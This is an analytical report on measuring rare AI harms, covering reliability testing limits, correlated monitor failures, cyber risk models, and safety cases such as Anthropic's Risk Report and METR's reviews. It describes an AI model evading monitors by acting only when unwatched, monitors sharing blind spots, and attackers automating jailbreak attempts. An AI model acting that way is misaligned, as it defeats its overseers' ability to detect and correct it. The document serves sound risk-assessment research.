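| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 million years |

If one event occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about 4.7 million trials. Even OpenAI's study of 1.3 million conversations could not have ruled out a behaviour that occurs twice per million conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 200 cases daily.

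The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that someone would notice a failure. If the company's monitoring catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles. Repeating the same prompts can add very little information. If engineers run 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each, and failure depends mainly on the prompt, they have about 1,000 independent trials rather than a million, so the limit is 0.3% instead of 0.0003%.

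### The limits of reliability testing

Aircraft designers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites an American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

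NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical shortcut avoids this. Engineers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but reaching such low rates this way still takes too much testing. They can also run two separately written programs, so that one works when the other fails. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion hours. But if 1% of the failures are shared, both will fail together about once in ten million hours, which is 1,000 times as often. Butler and Finelli cited experiments in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Testing can't show that failures are independent at these rates either, because joint failures are as rare as the event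 in question.

AI companies rely on a similar assumption when they use one AI model to monitor another. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one in 1,000 sessions, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of the harmful actions in its test set. Multiplying the two rates gives one missed attempt per million sessions. But if the models learned from similar data and share blind spots, the monitor might miss a tenth of this agent's attempts, which is one missed attempt per 10,000 sessions.

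Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, and a program then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is:

P = t / (t + s)

A program with 1,000 failure-free hours therefore has only an even chance of another 1,000. To be 99% confident of the next 1,000 hours, its users would first need 99,000 failure-free hours. Greater confidence has to come from evidence other than the test record. Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources, including good engineering practice and analysis of the program's structure. They concluded that combining them would raise the demonstrable reliability, but not enough to reach the most extreme targets.

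Ordinary testing is still useful if these arguments are right. The invented company, for example, could show within two years that its agents make a certain serious mistake in fewer than one deployment per 1,000. But the arguments apply to a finished program that receives typical inputs, and AI systems often meet neither condition.

If the company replaces the model inside its agents every three months, it collects only about 500 deployment-years of evidence on each model. A clean record then limits the yearly rate for any one model to 0.6%. The company can pool the four records only by assuming that each new model is no more dangerous than the last. That assumption is weakest when the new model is more capable.

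Attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If a random attempt to get around a model's safeguards has a one-in-a-million chance of working, someone who automates a million independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. They can then reuse or publish the successful prompt, and it could work almost every time for anyone who copies it. Three million clean conversations with ordinary users would provide almost no evidence about this risk.

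### Random and systematic failures

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to measuring software safety through random failures. Engineers can estimate the reliability of hardware from how often its parts fail, such as from radiation damage. Software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause, such as two processes changing the same data at once. Engineers can remove that cause only by changing the design or a similar factor. Khlaaf argues that treating these failures as random is technically infeasible and doesn't help engineers find the design flaws behind them.

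Littlewood and Strigini answer that software failures can look random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next. If one prompt in a million triggers a flaw, and users' prompts arrive at random, the flaw will cause about one failure per million prompts. This answer is good for accidents during normal use, but Khlaaf's objection is much stronger for deliberate misuse, where an attacker looks for the flaw and triggers it every time.

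Developers of conventional safety-critical software compensate by following increasingly rigorous design and checking procedures. Khlaaf doubts this would be enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The proposed remedy begins by defining the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. The invented company could likewise assess its booking agent for one task, one group of users and one list of tools.

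This makes the question more manageable, but answering it still requires evidence. Khlaaf's framework still rates each hazard with an index based on its probability multiplied by its severity, and somebody has to judge the probability of a harm that has never happened.

### Models of the path to harm

Analysts can study a rare harm by breaking it into steps that are common enough to test. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale example of this approach. It estimated the probabilities of smaller failures within a nuclear plant and combined them to estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident.

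Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, take this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. Each model multiplies four factors:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The following figures, for one type of fraud, are invented.

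| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | Police and security companies' records |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | Records of detected attacks |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | Trials with and without AI |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | Insurance claims |
| Expected yearly loss | $2 million | $5.85 million | |

Unlike CORTEX likelihood ratings, these figures are specific enough to test against evidence. The total can also be tested. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage but yearly estimates of real harm don't change, analysts can easily see that the model needs review.

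A product of uncertain factors is very uncertain, though. Suppose each of the four figures in the "With AI" column could be three times too high or three times too low. If the errors are independent, the total could be off by a factor of about 3², or 9, so the yearly loss could be from $650,000 to $53 million. If all four errors go the same way, the factor is 3⁴, or 81. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

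The SaferAI models link each factor to results on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of AI systems' hacking ability. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors would change as AI systems solved harder tasks. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. To produce estimates for all the scenarios, the researchers also had AI models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the AI models' estimates for implausible values.

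In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. But the human experts disagreed more about harder tasks, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human experts and were more confident, especially about advanced AI. If the humans were right, relying on the simulated estimates would understate both the greatest dangers and the uncertainty about them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

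*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to replace vague limits in companies' safety policies. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. Google DeepMind's policy, for instance, refers to "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks" without giving an amount. The paper's case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. A very small network for phishing might use the following invented probabilities.

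| Message | Recipient | Chance of clicking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing | Untrained | 20% |
| Convincing | Trained | 5% |
| Unconvincing | Untrained | 5% |
| Unconvincing | Trained | 1% |

If half the recipients have had training and AI raises the share of convincing messages from 30% to 80%, the overall chance of a click rises from 5.9% to 10.6%. Training everyone would then reduce it to 4.2%. A network can show whether a defence would offset a new danger. An experiment could check each row of the table separately.

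These tables can become too large to be practical. Two yes-or-no causes need four rows, but ten need 1,024, and experts would have to guess most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers sending more messages because earlier ones worked. Like the SaferAI models, it depends on people's judgement wherever data are missing. Even if the first estimates are poor, both approaches improve on a hand-built score because their judgements are easier to find and correct than its weights.

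### What researchers can check without a catastrophe

The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with past events, as insurers do with flood records. In a September 2026 paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues explain why this isn't possible for catastrophic AI risks. The events haven't happened, and records of near misses are poor. Waiting for enough catastrophes to test a model would also defeat its purpose.

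The workshop's participants suggested several partial substitutes, including sensitivity analysis. In the fraud model above, a threefold error in any factor changes the total threefold, so no factor can safely be ignored. In a model that adds several kinds of loss, even a large error in a minor loss might not matter.

Analysts can also check whether the inputs rank the same in importance when different experts supply the estimates. If the number of attackers contributes most to the risk under one panel's estimates, but the chance of success contributes most under another's, analysts don't know which to study first. A stable ranking is reassuring about the model's structure, although the panels may share mistakes.

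Uplift trials can test individual parts of a risk model against real results. Researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their performance on a task, such as a hacking challenge, with that of participants without access. In the invented fraud model, AI raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level would require about 3,800 independent attempts in each group. Participants in a laboratory may also behave differently from criminals. The comparison will become harder as AI spreads, because fewer people will work without it.

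Comparing several models of the same risk can show how much an answer depends on their assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly loss but both predict that training staff would prevent more of it than a new spam filter would. The paper compares this to weather forecasting, where forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that predict better. The comparison only partly holds, because forecasters learn which models predict well by checking them against the weather every day. Without outcomes to check against, people would have to weight models of catastrophic AI risks by judgement, as they do with the components of a hand-built score.

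The participants also recommended recording the assumption behind every number and the evidence for it, and updating the model when an assumption fails instead of waiting for a yearly review. For example, if the fraud model assumes that attackers need to speak their victims' language, the release of a fluent translation tool should prompt an immediate revision, even if nobody has yet reported an increase in fraud.

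Jackson and colleagues concede that coherence and stability don't guarantee that a model represents real risk accurately. Uplift trials provide stronger evidence because their results can contradict the model, but they test only the steps the model includes. If attackers find a route nobody thought of, the total risk estimate could be far too low even if every tested component is correct.

### Whether such models can be verified

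Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, even with good data. Their examples included models of how groundwater might carry waste away from an underground store. Verifying a model means establishing that it is true. This is possible only in a closed system, where every relevant factor is known, and natural systems are open. A correct prediction doesn't prove the model right, because errors can cancel out and a different model might have made the same prediction.

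A serious problem for forecasts about new technology is that models can fit past data equally well but predict very different effects. In an invented example, one model assumes that there are 1,000 attackers, each with a 0.1% chance of success per year. Another assumes that there are ten, each with a 10% chance. Both predict an average of one successful attack a year, so years of records matching that rate wouldn't show which was right. If AI then adds five percentage points to every attacker's chance, the first model predicts 51 successes a year and the second predicts 1.5. A regulator couldn't tell from the old records which forecast to believe.

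AI systems used by millions of people are at least as open as groundwater systems. Oreskes and colleagues would therefore object to calling a model of AI catastrophe "validated", however many internal checks it had passed. But they accepted that observations can confirm a model to a degree, and they considered models useful for challenging assumptions and finding where more data are needed.

Their argument rules out certainty, which decision makers rarely have anyway. Nobody can verify a weather model with certainty, but people sensibly rely on one whose forecasts have been right thousands of times. A model of catastrophic AI risk, however, may never have its final estimate confirmed even once.

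### Partial evidence for limited uses

A defender of these models can reply that companies will release AI systems and governments will regulate them whether or not a verified model exists. A model with a few tested parts and a list of its assumptions is likely to be better than an unstated guess. The workshop paper suggests that rough estimates or lower bounds may be adequate for deciding which safeguards to work on first, but that enforcing a limit on risk may require conservative upper bounds.

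Analysts can model only some of the ways an AI system could cause harm, so their estimate of total losses will tend to be too low. An incomplete model can therefore justify holding a system back, but it can't show that the system is safe to release. Suppose a regulator limits a system's expected yearly losses to $5 million. If well-supported estimates for fraud alone come to $5.85 million, the system is over the limit, and adding other harms can only increase the total. If the estimate for fraud is $1 million, the system could still be far over the limit because of harms that nobody modelled.

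The same reasoning applies less well to hand-built scores, because they aren't expressed as losses or probabilities that a regulator could compare with a limit. Partial evidence can mislead even when the goal is only to set priorities. For example, a model that leaves out attacks by a company's own staff will undervalue every safeguard against them.

### Decisions based on a reviewed argument

Some researchers would base the decision on a written argument instead of a number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Scores and risk models can be part of the evidence. Unlike a formula, an argument can address a danger that has no indicator, and a reviewer can ask about a danger the company left out.

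Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example. Its section on misalignment, which here means AI models acting on aims their developers didn't intend, makes eight main claims. The first is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the systems that monitor them. A later claim is that Anthropic would probably stop most harmful behaviour inside the company, because a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some where Anthropic could see them, and staff would notice at least one and respond.

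Writing the argument out shows how much it depends on the first claim. If monitoring catches 30% of attempts and a model makes ten independent ones, there is a 97% chance of catching at least one. But a model that could tell when it was being monitored might make all ten attempts when it was not. The whole argument is also less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the whole argument has a 66% chance.

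METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

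This is the best evidence for reviewed arguments. If Anthropic and METR had each given only a risk rating, both would have said "low" and appeared to agree. Yet their reasons have very different implications for the next model. Good safeguards might still work on a more capable model, but its developer could no longer rely on it being incapable of causing harm.

The review also shows how limited this kind of checking can be. METR describes it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, although it removed nothing. Some examples found only in the internal version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of the published report couldn't have reached the same judgement.

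More access doesn't necessarily solve that problem. In November, METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't weigh for themselves.

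Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise to cleanly confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators. That would make mistakes in an argument easier to find, but it wouldn't show how often arguments that pass review are wrong, because, as with scores, there is no record of catastrophes to compare them with.
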